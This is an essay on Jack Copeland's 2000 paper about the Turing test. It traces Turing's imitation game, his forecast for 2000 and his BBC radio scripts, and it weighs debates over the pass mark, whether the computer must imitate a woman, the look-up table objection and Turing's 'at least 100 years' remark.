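# Jack Copeland's 2000 Paper on the Turing Test and Turing's Forecast for the Year 2000

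## The imitation game, the 1950 forecast and the radio scripts

The Turing test is a proposed way to judge whether a computer can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one a computer, and has to say which is the computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), a wartime codebreaker who later worked at Manchester with one of the first electronic computers, described the test in 1950 under the name "imitation game". In the same paper he forecast how well a computer would play it in about fifty years. In 2000 the philosopher B. Jack Copeland used the scripts of two BBC radio programmes in which Turing had talked about thinking machines to argue that people had widely misread the test.

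### The rules

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started with a game for three people and no computer. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator of either sex sits in another. The interrogator knows the pair only as X and Y, questions both, and then says which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Asked about his hair, he might claim to have a shingle with nine-inch strands. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing supposed that her best plan was probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can say the same. Everyone types, ideally over a teleprinter link, so that the interrogator can't identify the players by their voices.

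Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether interrogators would make as many mistakes in this version as in the original one. He offered this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering the original question from the ordinary meanings of its words would amount to taking an opinion poll.

At that point in the paper, the other hidden player is still a woman. Some pages later, Turing gave her part to a man, and commentators have argued over whether he wanted the computer to pass for a woman specifically. Copeland thinks he probably did not. The philosopher James Moor also defended the version in which the players' sex plays no part, and called it the standard interpretation in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (Moor, 2001).

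Copeland (2000) described that version in *The Turing Test*, written for the website AlanTuring.net. The players are a computer, an interrogator and a hidden human, whom Copeland calls the "foil". The foil takes over the woman's job of helping the interrogator. The computer takes over the man's job and may do whatever it can to force a wrong identification. It can deny being a computer, or respond to a request for a huge multiplication with a long pause and a wrong answer. Turing seems to have used that last trick in his own specimen questions. In one of them, the hidden player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low, and Turing doesn't comment on the error.

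The interrogator may raise almost any subject but cannot demand a physical demonstration, since Turing wanted to separate intellectual abilities from bodily ones. He had in mind conversation well above small talk. In another of his sample dialogues, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the machine's sonnet, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", and they argue about whether Mr Pickwick would mind being compared to one, since Christmas is a winter's day.

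Only digital computers may take the machine's part. Turing was asking whether some imaginable computer would do well, not whether all computers would or whether those of 1950 would.

### The forecast

Turing made the forecast later in the paper, before he went through the objections. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play well enough that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would have at most a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly.

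*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950, so Turing's "about fifty years" means around 2000, give or take a few years. Turing said only that it would be *possible* to program such a computer. Strictly, the forecast could have come true without anybody building the machine or staging the contest, though it would then be hard to know whether it had.

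The storage figure has no unit in the sentence itself. Turing had supplied one earlier, by defining storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in:

storage capacity = log₂ (number of states)

Storage capacity is the number of binary digits a machine can hold. A wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6. The Manchester computer had about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states, so its capacity was about 165,000. Turing was therefore imagining a store of a billion binary digits, which is 125 megabytes, or roughly 6,000 times the Manchester computer's capacity.

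Turing specified an "average interrogator", which ruled out basing the forecast on specialists, but he did not say who counts as average. Earlier in the 1950 paper he imagined using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. The 70 per cent makes most sense as a figure of that kind, because a single game yields only one right or wrong answer.

Turing specified five minutes of questioning but did not say whether each of the two hidden players gets five minutes or they share the time. If they share it equally, the computer has to answer questions for only two and a half minutes.

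Turing stated the percentage as a maximum for right answers. If at most 70 identifications in 100 are right, at least 30 are wrong. Exactly one of the two hidden players is the computer, so an interrogator who tossed a coin would be right half the time. If nobody could tell the computer from a human being, interrogators would also be right only 50 per cent of the time. Interrogators who are right 70 per cent of the time are still doing a good deal better than chance.

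How much better? Suppose that an interrogator really detects the computer in some fraction *k* of games and guesses in all the others. The proportion of right identifications is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2

and this equals 0.7 when *k* is 0.4. On this simple model the forecast would hold for a computer that interrogators caught out in two games of every five. It is a more modest prediction than "computers will be indistinguishable from people", and whether Turing meant the same 70 per cent to serve as the pass mark of the test is a further question, on which Copeland has a definite view.

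Turing followed this with a second forecast, about how people would talk. Although he called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", he expected usage and educated opinion to change so much by the end of the century that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast could prove right or wrong regardless of how well computers played the imitation game.

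Educated opinion still had to change before it would accept talk of thinking machines. Martin Armstrong reviewed Turing's first broadcast on the subject, in May 1951, for the BBC's weekly *The Listener* and complained that the idea of a thinking machine rested on "a misuse of words". *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) quotes the review, the only one Jones could find for any talk in the series.

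### The broadcasts and what survives of them

Turing might easily never have got on the air. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Copeland's colleague Diane Proudfoot, reports that a BBC producer named Archibald Clow met Turing in Manchester in 1950, noticed a hesitation in his speech and advised against using him. Christopher Holme, a senior figure at the BBC, disagreed and wanted Turing to have the fullest opportunity to develop his argument, over more than one talk if necessary. Holme did not find the *Mind* paper especially wild, and took Turing to be declaring his faith in what people could practically achieve "in the immediate future".

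The BBC broadcast the talks on the Third Programme, its radio service for serious music, literature and discussion, where a typical broadcast reached around 90,000 people. Turing's first, "Can Digital Computers Think?", aired on 15 May 1951 and again on 3 July. It was the third of five talks by British computing pioneers, each about twenty minutes long. The opening speaker, Douglas Hartree, had warned listeners not to conclude that a machine which modifies its own program is thinking for itself. Turing, by contrast, defended the view that it was "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains. He also presented a version of the imitation game, which he compared to a viva voce examination with the questions and answers typed.

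The second programme was a four-man discussion, "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" The BBC recorded it in London on 10 January 1952, broadcast it on 14 January and repeated it on 23 January. Turing's fellow speakers were Max Newman, a mathematician who had taught him at Cambridge and was now a professor at Manchester; Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher; and Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon whose views Turing had attacked in *Mind*. They pressed him on points that the 1950 paper had covered briefly or not at all, such as what the interrogator may ask and what tricks the computer may use. Newman also got Turing to estimate how long it would be before a machine stood any chance, and much of the later argument about Turing's forecast concerns his reply.

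The BBC recorded the 1951 talks on acetate discs, which have not survived, and the 1952 discussion exists only on paper. Turing's 1951 talk survives in two texts. One is a transcript that BBC clerical staff typed from the discs soon afterwards; Jones found places in the series' transcripts where the typists had plainly misunderstood a speaker. The other is Turing's own script, in the archive of King's College, Cambridge. The same archive holds two copies of an undated typescript of the 1952 discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). One copy has a note by Turing's mother saying that she is sending it with the BBC's consent. The final version, which the speakers used, is in the BBC's Written Archives Centre.

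The word "discussion" may mislead, because the four men were reading from prepared text, as was normal on radio at the time. According to Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article, all of them departed from the original script before the broadcast, Turing most of all. It is therefore hard to dismiss anything he said as a slip of the tongue. But the programme was jointly prepared for the general public, so it would be rash to rely on a single phrase as heavily as one might on a phrase in *Mind*.

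Andrew Hodges had discussed both broadcasts in his biography of Turing before Copeland took them up. But the scripts were hard to obtain, and the editor of the 1992 volume of Turing's collected works on machine intelligence had left them out. Copeland published the two texts for the first time in 1999, in the fifteenth volume of the series *Machine Intelligence*, along with Turing's 1951 Manchester lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He reprinted the broadcasts in *The Essential Turing*, his 2004 collection of Turing's writings.

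### Copeland's paper

Copeland teaches at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand. A year after his edition of the scripts, he published "The Turing Test", a twenty-one-page paper, in *Minds and Machines*. The November 2000 issue was devoted entirely to the fiftieth anniversary of Turing's article. Copeland's paper follows a long survey, "Turing Test: 50 Years Later", and precedes three papers by Susan Sterrett, Saul Traiger and Gualtiero Piccinini on how to read Turing's rules (dblp, *Minds and Machines, Volume 10*). Moor (2003) put Copeland's paper first in *The Turing Test*, a collection of fourteen papers. (The book, the paper and the website article all have the same title.) In his preface, Moor listed the questions he thought the anniversary had raised, beginning with how to understand the test in light of Turing's newly published material.

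Only the paper's abstract and first page are openly available. On the first page, Copeland disagrees with the usual view that artificial intelligence began in 1956, the year of a famous summer conference at Dartmouth College, because people in Britain had by then been working on machine intelligence for about ten years. Turing himself had circulated a typed paper on the subject, now lost, among his wartime colleagues at the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park.

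Copeland says in the abstract that the test is much misunderstood, that the new material "dispels a number of philosophical myths" about it, and that the test, once properly understood, "withstands objections that are popularly believed to be fatal". He does not name the myths there, but Proudfoot, in an article written some fifteen years later that credits Copeland with the argument, lists three: that Turing was offering a definition of thinking, that he predicted a machine would pass around the turn of the century, and that machines which obviously do not think could pass.

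Copeland's abstract makes both historical claims about Turing's views and philosophical claims about the merits of the test. Turing's scripts are direct evidence of what he meant, but they can help defend the test only against objections that depend on misreading him. Copeland thinks some well-known objections do. In his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, he considers the look-up table machine, an imaginary computer that converses only by finding stored replies in a vast table. It would play the game perfectly and, presumably, would not be thinking. One such imaginary case is enough to refute a definition of thinking, since a definition has to hold in every possible world. But Turing said in the 1952 discussion that he did not want to give a definition, and Copeland replies that the test needs to be reliable only in the actual world, where nobody could store such a table or search it in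 a reasonable time.

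## What counts as passing, on Copeland's reading

Copeland disagrees with the usual view of the test about whether it defines thinking, how to score it, whom the computer has to imitate, and whether the look-up table machine refutes it. He argues all four points in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing*, but they are older. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, cites the 2003 reprint of the *Minds and Machines* paper for all four. She traces the point about definition further back, to Copeland's 1993 textbook on artificial intelligence and a 1976 article by Moor.

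### Whether the test defines thinking

Copeland names three authors who took Turing to be defining thinking or intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block called the definition "behaviorist", meaning it equates intelligence with behaving in certain ways. Hodges, Turing's biographer, called it operational, meaning it defines a word by a procedure for checking whether the word applies. The psychologist Robert French, in *The Turing Test: the first 50 years* (2000), credited Turing with "an elegant operational definition of thinking".

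Copeland's main evidence in 2004 is a passage from the 1950 paper in which Turing considers whether the game is unfair to machines. Turing notes that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one", but replies only that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays well.

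Turing was therefore allowing that a thinking machine might fail. A definition of thinking can't allow that, because it has to give a condition that is both sufficient (whatever meets it thinks) and necessary (whatever thinks meets it). Copeland draws a comparison with spontaneous breathing, which is enough to establish that someone is alive, though a person can be alive without it. Likewise, he says, success in the game is "arguably" sufficient for thinking but is not necessary. In a later popular essay, *How Did Alan Turing Propose to Test Whether a Computer Can Think?*, Copeland drops the "arguably". He says that a computer that passes the test thinks, but that nothing follows if it fails, just as a student may fail an exam because of flu.

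In the 1952 broadcast, Turing declined to define thinking. He said that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He also said that asking whether machines can pass the test is not the same as asking whether they think, but that it was close enough for their discussion.

Copeland has persuaded even some of his critics that Turing did not intend to define thinking. The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott agrees in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), and finds it hard to believe that anyone would defend such a definition. Hodges did not change his mind. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, quotes the 2014 edition of Hodges's biography of Turing, which still uses the phrase "an operational definition".

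The texts favour Copeland here, but he has shown only that Turing did not make passing *necessary* for thinking. The claim that passing is *sufficient* is still a bold one about what behaviour can establish, and the look-up table machine is a problem for that claim too.

### The man-woman game as the pass mark

On Copeland's reading, a machine passes if interrogators "decide wrongly as often" as they do in the man-woman game. He takes this standard from the question that Turing put in place of "Can machines think?", not from the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast, which people often take to be the pass mark. Hodges had dismissed the man-woman game as a red herring, but Copeland replies that it is part of the procedure for scoring the test.

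To apply the rule, one has to run both games and count. Let *M* be the proportion of man-woman games in which interrogators correctly pick out the woman, and *C* the proportion of computer games in which they correctly pick out the computer. The computer does well if

*C* ≤ *M*

Suppose that interrogators are right in 70 per cent of the games against some computer, so it fools them in 30 per cent. The computer fails if men fool interrogators in 40 per cent of man-woman games, but passes if men fool them in only 25 per cent. So a computer could fulfil the 1950 forecast exactly, and we still wouldn't know whether it had passed without the results of the man-woman games.

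Both percentages are estimates from a limited number of games, and Turing did not say how many to play. By the usual statistical standard, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. Distinguishing 60 per cent from 70 per cent by that standard would take about 170 games of each kind, and distinguishing 70 per cent from 75 per cent would take about 600.

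The rule can also be very strict or very lenient, depending on how well the men of a particular time and place can pass for women in typed conversation, which seems an odd basis for judging machine intelligence. If men were so good at this that interrogators could only guess, *M* would be 50 per cent and the computer would have to be indistinguishable from a human being. If interrogators caught the men 90 per cent of the time, a computer that they caught 85 per cent of the time would pass.

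There is no agreed rule for passing the test. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* lists three approaches: using the numbers in the forecast, asking whether the machine does better than chance at convincing interrogators that it is the human, and comparing it with the man-woman game. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) finds that Turing set no strict threshold and that later writers often cite a threshold of 66.7 to 70 per cent correct identifications. It also cites a stricter proposal by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, under which the machine's success rate must not be significantly below 50 per cent. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* treats the percentage as an adjustable part of the test, which Turing fixed only for his forecast. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) adopts Copeland's rule for scoring, under the name "the Copeland interpretation".

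Copeland does not always state the rule. In his July 2000 web article, a computer passes if "sufficiently many interrogators" can't tell it from the human being, and in the later popular essay it passes if judges are mistaken "often enough". Neither piece mentions the man-woman game.

Turing also left that game out of the rules he gave on the radio in 1952. In the discussion with Newman and colleagues, he replaced the single interrogator with a jury. Each juror questions one hidden player at a time, and the jury has to judge "quite a number of times". Sometimes the player is a man, because otherwise, Turing pointed out, jurors might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

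Turing did not quantify "considerable", and the 1950 percentages can't be applied to a test with only one hidden player, because the result then depends on how readily jurors say "machine". A computer that jurors took for a man 30 per cent of the time would be impressive if they recognised real men as men only 35 per cent of the time, but much less so if they recognised them 95 per cent of the time. Turing's design included real men, but he did not propose this comparison.

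Copeland bases his criterion for passing on a question in Turing's 1950 paper that Turing did not repeat on the radio. His is still the best-supported reading of that paper, since Turing gave the question such a prominent role, but it is weaker as an account of what Turing always had in mind.

### Whether the computer must pass for a woman

Copeland takes his pass mark from a sentence that also causes him some difficulty, because it gives the machine the *man's* part. Read literally, the sentence requires the machine to pass for a woman, as the man did.

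Sterrett and Traiger both published versions of this reading in the anniversary issue of *Minds and Machines*. Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's Two Tests For Intelligence*, argues that Turing described two tests and wrongly presented them as equivalent. In the one she calls the Original Imitation Game Test, the machine takes the man's place and we compare how well the two do. In the other, more familiar test, the interrogator tries to identify the machine. The two tests can give different results, and Sterrett prefers the original game. A man who has to pass for a woman can't rely on the answers he would normally give. He needs resourcefulness and a critical attitude to his own habits, which Sterrett considers features of intelligence. Twenty years later, she stressed that people are playing a game in both tests, not having a casual conversation.

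In 2004, Copeland argued against the literal reading by citing the later passage in which a man plays against the machine, as well as Turing's broadcasts. In the 1951 talk, Turing asked whether a computer can "imitate a brain", and in 1952 he said the machine has to "pretend to be a man". Copeland still called the literal reading only "rather unlikely".

Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Turing's Rules for the Imitation Game* (2003), also defends the standard reading. Proudfoot finds Piccinini, Moor and Copeland persuasive on this, though she says her own account of the test works on either reading. The specimen questions also support the standard reading. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in *Turing Test: 50 Years Later*, point out that nobody trying to work out a player's sex would normally ask about poetry, arithmetic and chess.

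Sterrett may still be right that the original game is the better test. Copeland's evidence is about which test Turing intended, and Turing could have described a better one in his opening paragraphs without realizing it. Sterrett's reading also makes more sense of the scoring, because if the man and the machine both have to pass for a woman, their error rates are directly comparable. Saygin and colleagues think Turing chose this strange setup because it makes both players impostors, with the woman as a neutral standard for judging how well each one fakes.

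Copeland can't adopt that explanation unchanged. On his reading, interrogators look for a woman in one game and for a computer in the other. They would presumably ask different questions, so being right 70 per cent of the time may not mean the same thing in both games. The pass mark therefore fits awkwardly with an ungendered computer, but this doesn't show that Copeland has misread Turing, who may not have noticed the difficulty.

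### The look-up table machine

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published the look-up table objection in 1956, against what they took to be Turing's definition of thinking. Philosophers usually credit it to Block, who worked it out in detail in 1981. Copeland had made the objection himself in his 1993 textbook.

McDermott describes Block's machine, which Block said "has the intelligence of a toaster". Someone first lists every possible one-hour conversation in which one speaker comes across as an ordinary person. The list would include Turing's exchange about Mr Pickwick. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it finds the conversations that match everything typed so far and picks again, until the hour is up.

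Copeland replies that the test has to be reliable only in the actual world. His reply concerns what he calls the Turing Test Principle, that if *x* plays the imitation game satisfactorily, then *x* thinks. If this were a definition, the mere possibility of a lookup-table machine that plays satisfactorily without thinking would refute it, just as the mere possibility of a married bachelor would refute the definition of "bachelor". But Copeland finds no sign that Turing claimed, or needed to claim, more than that the principle is actually true.

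The table could not fit in the actual universe. McDermott limits the interrogator to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and estimates that this still leaves about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, each far smaller than any particle. There isn't room even for the entries needed for the machine's first reply, so cutting the test from an hour to Turing's five minutes wouldn't help. Block accepts that the machine is "only logically possible, not physically possible", according to Proudfoot.

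Copeland also finds a hint of this reply in the 1952 broadcast. Newman remarked that one could write a routine in an hour or two that would make the Manchester computer find the best move in chess by trying every possible variation, if one didn't mind waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that time was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty". In 2004 Copeland said only that the exchange "perhaps" suggests how Turing would have met the objection. He was right to be cautious, because the two men were discussing exhaustive search in chess and neither mentioned a table of conversations. Turing went on to say that since brains manage these things in a reasonable time, the difficulties might be smaller than they looked. He seems to have been thinking about the prospects for machine intelligence in general. Proudfoot goes too far when she infers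 from the exchange that Turing was aware of the threat from the table.

However, the reply doesn't depend on whether Turing thought of it. The possible worlds matter if one wants the test for practical purposes, though McDermott admits he doesn't see what difference they make. A shop's banknote detector isn't faulty just because a forger who could copy notes atom by atom would fool it. Similarly, the fact that an impossible machine could pass the test gives us no reason to distrust a pass by a real one.

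Block, though, wanted to show that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. A machine that nobody could build serves that purpose, and Copeland's reply does not refute Block's conclusion. Copeland agrees that the giant database "obviously" does not think.

The reply is incomplete even as a practical defence. The principle is true in the actual world only if no unthinking program that someone might really build can pass, and the size of the table rules out only the table. Block wondered about a hybrid that combines a relatively small number of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. McDermott replies that nobody has realistically proposed how to shrink the table significantly without doing serious research on language and knowledge, at which point the program is no longer trivial. That is a good answer to anyone who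 thinks a few tricks would be enough, but it doesn't prove that every program able to pass would think. Copeland still needs an argument for that.

McDermott responds by questioning whether the table machine is mindless. If cognitive scientists had a working computational model of a human mind, a program could in principle convert it automatically into an equivalent table. McDermott argues that if we said the model had mental states, we should say the same of the table, which is only an "optimized" version of it. He claims only that we can't dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table would be intelligent. If he is right, Copeland conceded too much by agreeing that the machine obviously doesn't think.

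### What a pass would show

Moor and Proudfoot agree with Copeland that Turing wasn't defining thinking, but they disagree about what a pass would show. Moor thinks that passing a rigorous test would give us good inductive grounds for believing that a machine thinks, though later evidence could overturn that belief. We explain what other people do by supposing that certain information processing goes on inside them, and he sees no reason why we couldn't learn about a computer's thinking in the same way. His view easily handles the look-up table machine, since anyone who found the table could withdraw the verdict.

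Proudfoot objects that Turing wasn't merely looking for signs of some hidden inner process. She relies on a section of his 1948 report headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". There he says that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He then describes an early version of the imitation game. A poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine" (a person working through a chess program by hand) and may find it hard to tell which.

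Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, intelligence is "response-dependent", as some philosophers think colour is. On such a theory, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. In the 2020 paper, her version for computers is that *x* thinks if, in the actual world, *x* appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. Like Copeland, she treats this condition as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and she includes "in the actual world" to exclude the look-up table.

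Her reading explains some features of the game that are puzzling if Turing was a behaviourist. He had the machine deceive someone, put a human player beside it, and counted the interrogator's mistakes. If he had cared only about the machine's behaviour, he could have set it a series of tasks instead. Copeland's pass mark also fits her reading well, because it measures the machine's success by how people respond in another game.

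The 1948 passage is weaker support than Proudfoot needs, however. Turing was describing what makes us *regard* something as intelligent, and it doesn't follow that regarding it as intelligent helps to *make* it intelligent. Similarly, a doctor's training affects the diagnosis but doesn't help to make the patient ill.

The two accounts can give different verdicts if a machine passes and its engineers then explain exactly how it works. Moor could treat the explanation as new evidence, which might count for or against the machine. On Proudfoot's formula, the machine has already met a sufficient condition for thinking, so the verdict should stand. Yet Turing remarked in 1952 that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, they regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking.

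## Whether Turing expected a machine to pass by 2000

Many people, including French in an article first published in 1990, have read the 1950 forecast as a prediction that a computer would pass the test by about 2000. French thought Turing was wrong to expect that people could soon build such a machine, because an interrogator could always expose it by asking enough questions that people answer from associations they have picked up over a lifetime, such as how plausible an invented word would be as the name of a new breakfast cereal. He argued that a machine could hardly match people's answers unless it had experienced the world as we do.

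In a text from Kurzweil Technologies written before 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the test between 2020 and 2070. He calculated that this would take 70 to 120 years instead of Turing's 50, making Turing wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. According to *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, Turing claimed that people would generally accept computers as thinking by around 2000 because the machines would answer questions in a human-like way. This conflates his forecast about the game with his separate forecast about how people would talk. In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland (2004) complains that some writers even reverse Turing's figure and have him predict that computers will deceive the interrogator 70 per cent of the time.

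Copeland denies that Turing predicted a machine would pass by 2000. He argues partly that the figures in the forecast are not the pass mark, which he takes from the man-woman game. But this doesn't establish when Turing expected a pass. The forecast sets 70 per cent as the maximum chance of a correct identification, so it would also have come true if interrogators in 2000 could only guess, and even a computer that they identified 70 per cent of the time might pass by Copeland's standard. Copeland therefore needs other evidence about dates, which he finds in the 1952 discussion.

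### "At least 100 years"

Turing had just described the version of the test with a jury and added that he was not saying at present whether machines could pass it. Newman said he would like to be there for the match, but asked whether it would be a long time from now if the machine was to "stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

In this reply, Turing said it would be at least a hundred years from the broadcast, or January 2052 at the earliest, before a machine stood a chance of passing. He did not say that one would pass then, or ever. If he meant this literally, he can't have expected at that point that a machine would pass by 2000.

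Taken just as literally, though, the reply conflicts with the 1950 forecast. A player who wins three games in ten does stand some chance, and Turing had said that programmers could get a computer to that level in about fifty years. Copeland resolves the conflict by reading the two statements as being about different degrees of success. He writes cautiously that the 1952 estimate "seems to concern success of a more substantial nature". He then restates that estimate as at least a hundred years before jurors are wrong about the computer as often as they are about the man in the man-woman game.

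This is an interpretation, since Turing had left the man-woman game out of the rules he gave on the radio. It also implies, though Copeland does not mention it, that Turing expected men to fool interrogators more than 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise, any computer that fulfilled the 1950 forecast would pass the test. Turing never said how well he thought the men would do.

### How the argument developed

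Copeland and Proudfoot published an early version of the argument in 1999 in *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, their review for *Mind* of two volumes of papers on Turing. One volume reprinted French's article, and they replied to him that Turing had made only one prediction of success in the test, the sentence containing the 70 per cent figure, and that it was a careful one. It could come true even if some questions would easily expose the computer, provided that an average interrogator was unlikely to think of them. French's question about the breakfast cereal seems a good example. Copeland and Proudfoot do not use the 1952 estimate in their reply, although elsewhere in the review they quote the discussion it comes from, to show that Turing did not want to define thinking.

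Copeland gives the date of 2052 in his 2004 commentary on the discussion, but crediting the 2000 paper with that claim would be unsafe. Neither the abstract nor the first page, which Moor reprinted in 2003, mentions the forecast. Copeland's web article of July 2000 gives no date for a pass either. Proudfoot later drew on the paper for several other points but did not cite it for anything about dates.

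Copeland was more forthright in June 2014, after the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot had passed. In a HuffPost article, *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, he wrote that Turing had said it would be "at least 2050" before a program could pass. He concluded that Turing obviously did not think that fooling 30 per cent of the judges in five-minute conversations counted as passing. Copeland had dropped the "seems" he used in 2004, and he now wrote of a machine passing rather than standing a chance. His inference also assumes that Turing had not changed his mind between 1950 and 1952, but Turing may have given two dates for the same event because he had revised his estimate.

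Proudfoot's 2015 IEEE Spectrum article lists the idea that Turing expected a machine to pass around the turn of the century as the second of three myths. Her evidence against it is Turing's 1952 reply, which she describes as being about when a machine would stand any chance. Her description is more exact than the one Copeland gave the year before.

One can separate the forecast from the pass mark without the radio scripts. The forecast lets interrogators be right up to 70 per cent of the time, well above chance, after only five minutes of conversation. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, argued from the 1950 text in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll (And It Was Not Passed)* (2014) that the forecast was a "throwaway remark" about progress towards passing. In his view, a machine passes only if nobody could tell its verbal abilities from a real person's, for a lifetime if need be. Kevin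 Korb, an artificial intelligence researcher, took Turing's figures as a sign of caution and not as conditions that define the test. In a list of predicted dates for human-level machine intelligence, he enters 2000 as "not really Turing". Harnad agrees with Copeland about the forecast but would presumably reject Copeland's pass mark, since he objects to settling the matter by counting how many people a machine fools.

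Writers for a general audience have repeated the 1952 estimate, not always accurately. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Turing Test Measures Something, But It's Not "Intelligence"* (2014), Dan Falk writes that Turing told a BBC interviewer, "in a more sober moment", that it would be 100 years before a machine passed. The questioner was Newman, and Turing said *at least* 100 years. Falk also treats the reply as a revised estimate for the same event as the 2000 forecast, a reading Copeland rejects. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science keeps the "at least" and applies the estimate to the unrestricted test, while describing Turing as confident that some machine would eventually pass.

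### The end of the century

Turing made another prediction between the two that Copeland compares, and it is harder to fit into Copeland's account. In *Can digital computers think?*, Turing (1951) told listeners that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain, but that he was inclined to believe someone would find such a program. He thought it "probable for instance that at the end of the century" people would be able to program a machine to answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult" to tell a man's replies from the machine's. He added that this was only his opinion and that there was plenty of room for others. The wording is reliable because Copeland's edition follows Turing's own typescript, including his handwritten corrections.

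Since Turing was imagining a typed examination, this is a prediction about a form of the imitation game. Copeland and Proudfoot were therefore wrong to say in their 1999 review that the 70 per cent sentence was his only prediction of success. The review cites an edition of the scripts that contains the 1951 talk. Copeland reprinted the talk in 2004, in the chapter just before the 1952 discussion, but his section on Turing's predictions compares only the statements of 1950 and 1952. Proudfoot doesn't mention the 1951 prediction when she dismisses the second myth, though her article is about both broadcasts.

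Turing said "probable", and he described a machine that would be extremely difficult, but not impossible, to tell from a person. He also gave no percentage, time limit or description of the questioner. The Aperiodical's *I've re-recorded Alan Turing's "Can Computers Think?" radio broadcasts* reads too much into the sentence when it calls it a "firm prediction" that computers would answer in a manner indistinguishable from a human being.

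Still, "extremely difficult" is a surprising description of a task at which people succeed 70 per cent of the time. Turing's phrase suggests a success rate nearer to 50 per cent. He also offered it as an example of a computer programmed to behave like a brain, not as a halfway stage.

### Reconciling the statements

Turing read his 1952 reply from a script, so the conflict can't be removed by dismissing the reply as a spoken aside. According to a note on the copy that Copeland printed, the BBC's Talks Department had not checked it against the version used on air, but Proudfoot, who knew that the speakers had made late changes, gives the same figure. A bigger problem is that Turing gave no reasons. His reply is one sentence long, and he was agreeing with a friend who had already suggested that it would take a long time.

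He may also have wanted to avoid sounding rash in that company. Later in the programme, Jefferson complained that Turing made it sound fairly easy, and recalled that people since Descartes had been promising an artificial man within a few years, "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50". Bernardo Gonçalves (2020), in a doctoral thesis at the University of São Paulo, argues that Turing's various imitation tests came out of a controversy with Hartree, Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. If he is right, Turing may have pitched his forecasts partly to suit his opponents, which is a reason to be wary of fitting them into a single timetable. This extends Gonçalves's argument, which is about why Turing proposed the tests, not when he expected a machine to win. Copeland's disagreements with Hodges are about the definition of thinking and the role of the man-woman game, not the date.

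Turing may have become more cautious in the eight months between the 1951 talk and the 1952 discussion, and there are some signs that he did. In 1951 he called success by the end of the century probable, but in 1952 he declined to say whether machines could pass at all. He also told Jefferson that a machine he had tried to teach learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of intervention before he got any results. Even the 1951 talk contains a reservation he had not made in 1950. His argument that a computer could imitate a brain required the brain's behaviour to be predictable by calculation, and he noted that the physicist Arthur Eddington thought quantum mechanics made this impossible even in theory.

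But the evidence for a steady retreat is thin. Clow, the BBC producer who met Turing in 1950, found him reluctant to talk along the lines of the *Mind* paper and suspected that hostile reactions had made him "excessively cautious". If so, he was less cautious by the following May, when he made his end-of-century prediction on the radio. In the 1952 discussion he did not say he was withdrawing the prediction, and he was hopeful about a "snowball effect", in which the more a machine had learnt, the more easily it would learn other things.

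Copeland's explanation, that Turing was talking about successes of different difficulty, works well for the predictions of 1950 and 1952. The 1950 forecast was about an average interrogator who had five minutes and would still usually identify the machine correctly. In 1952 nobody mentioned a time limit, and Newman, who had started the Manchester computer project, offered to write some of the questions himself just after Turing had said that jurors should not be expert about machines. Newman's phrase "no questions barred" doesn't mark the difference, since the interrogator of 1950 could already ask about almost anything. Turing could consistently have thought that a computer would fool ordinary people fairly often by 2000 but would have no hope of fooling Newman for another half-century.

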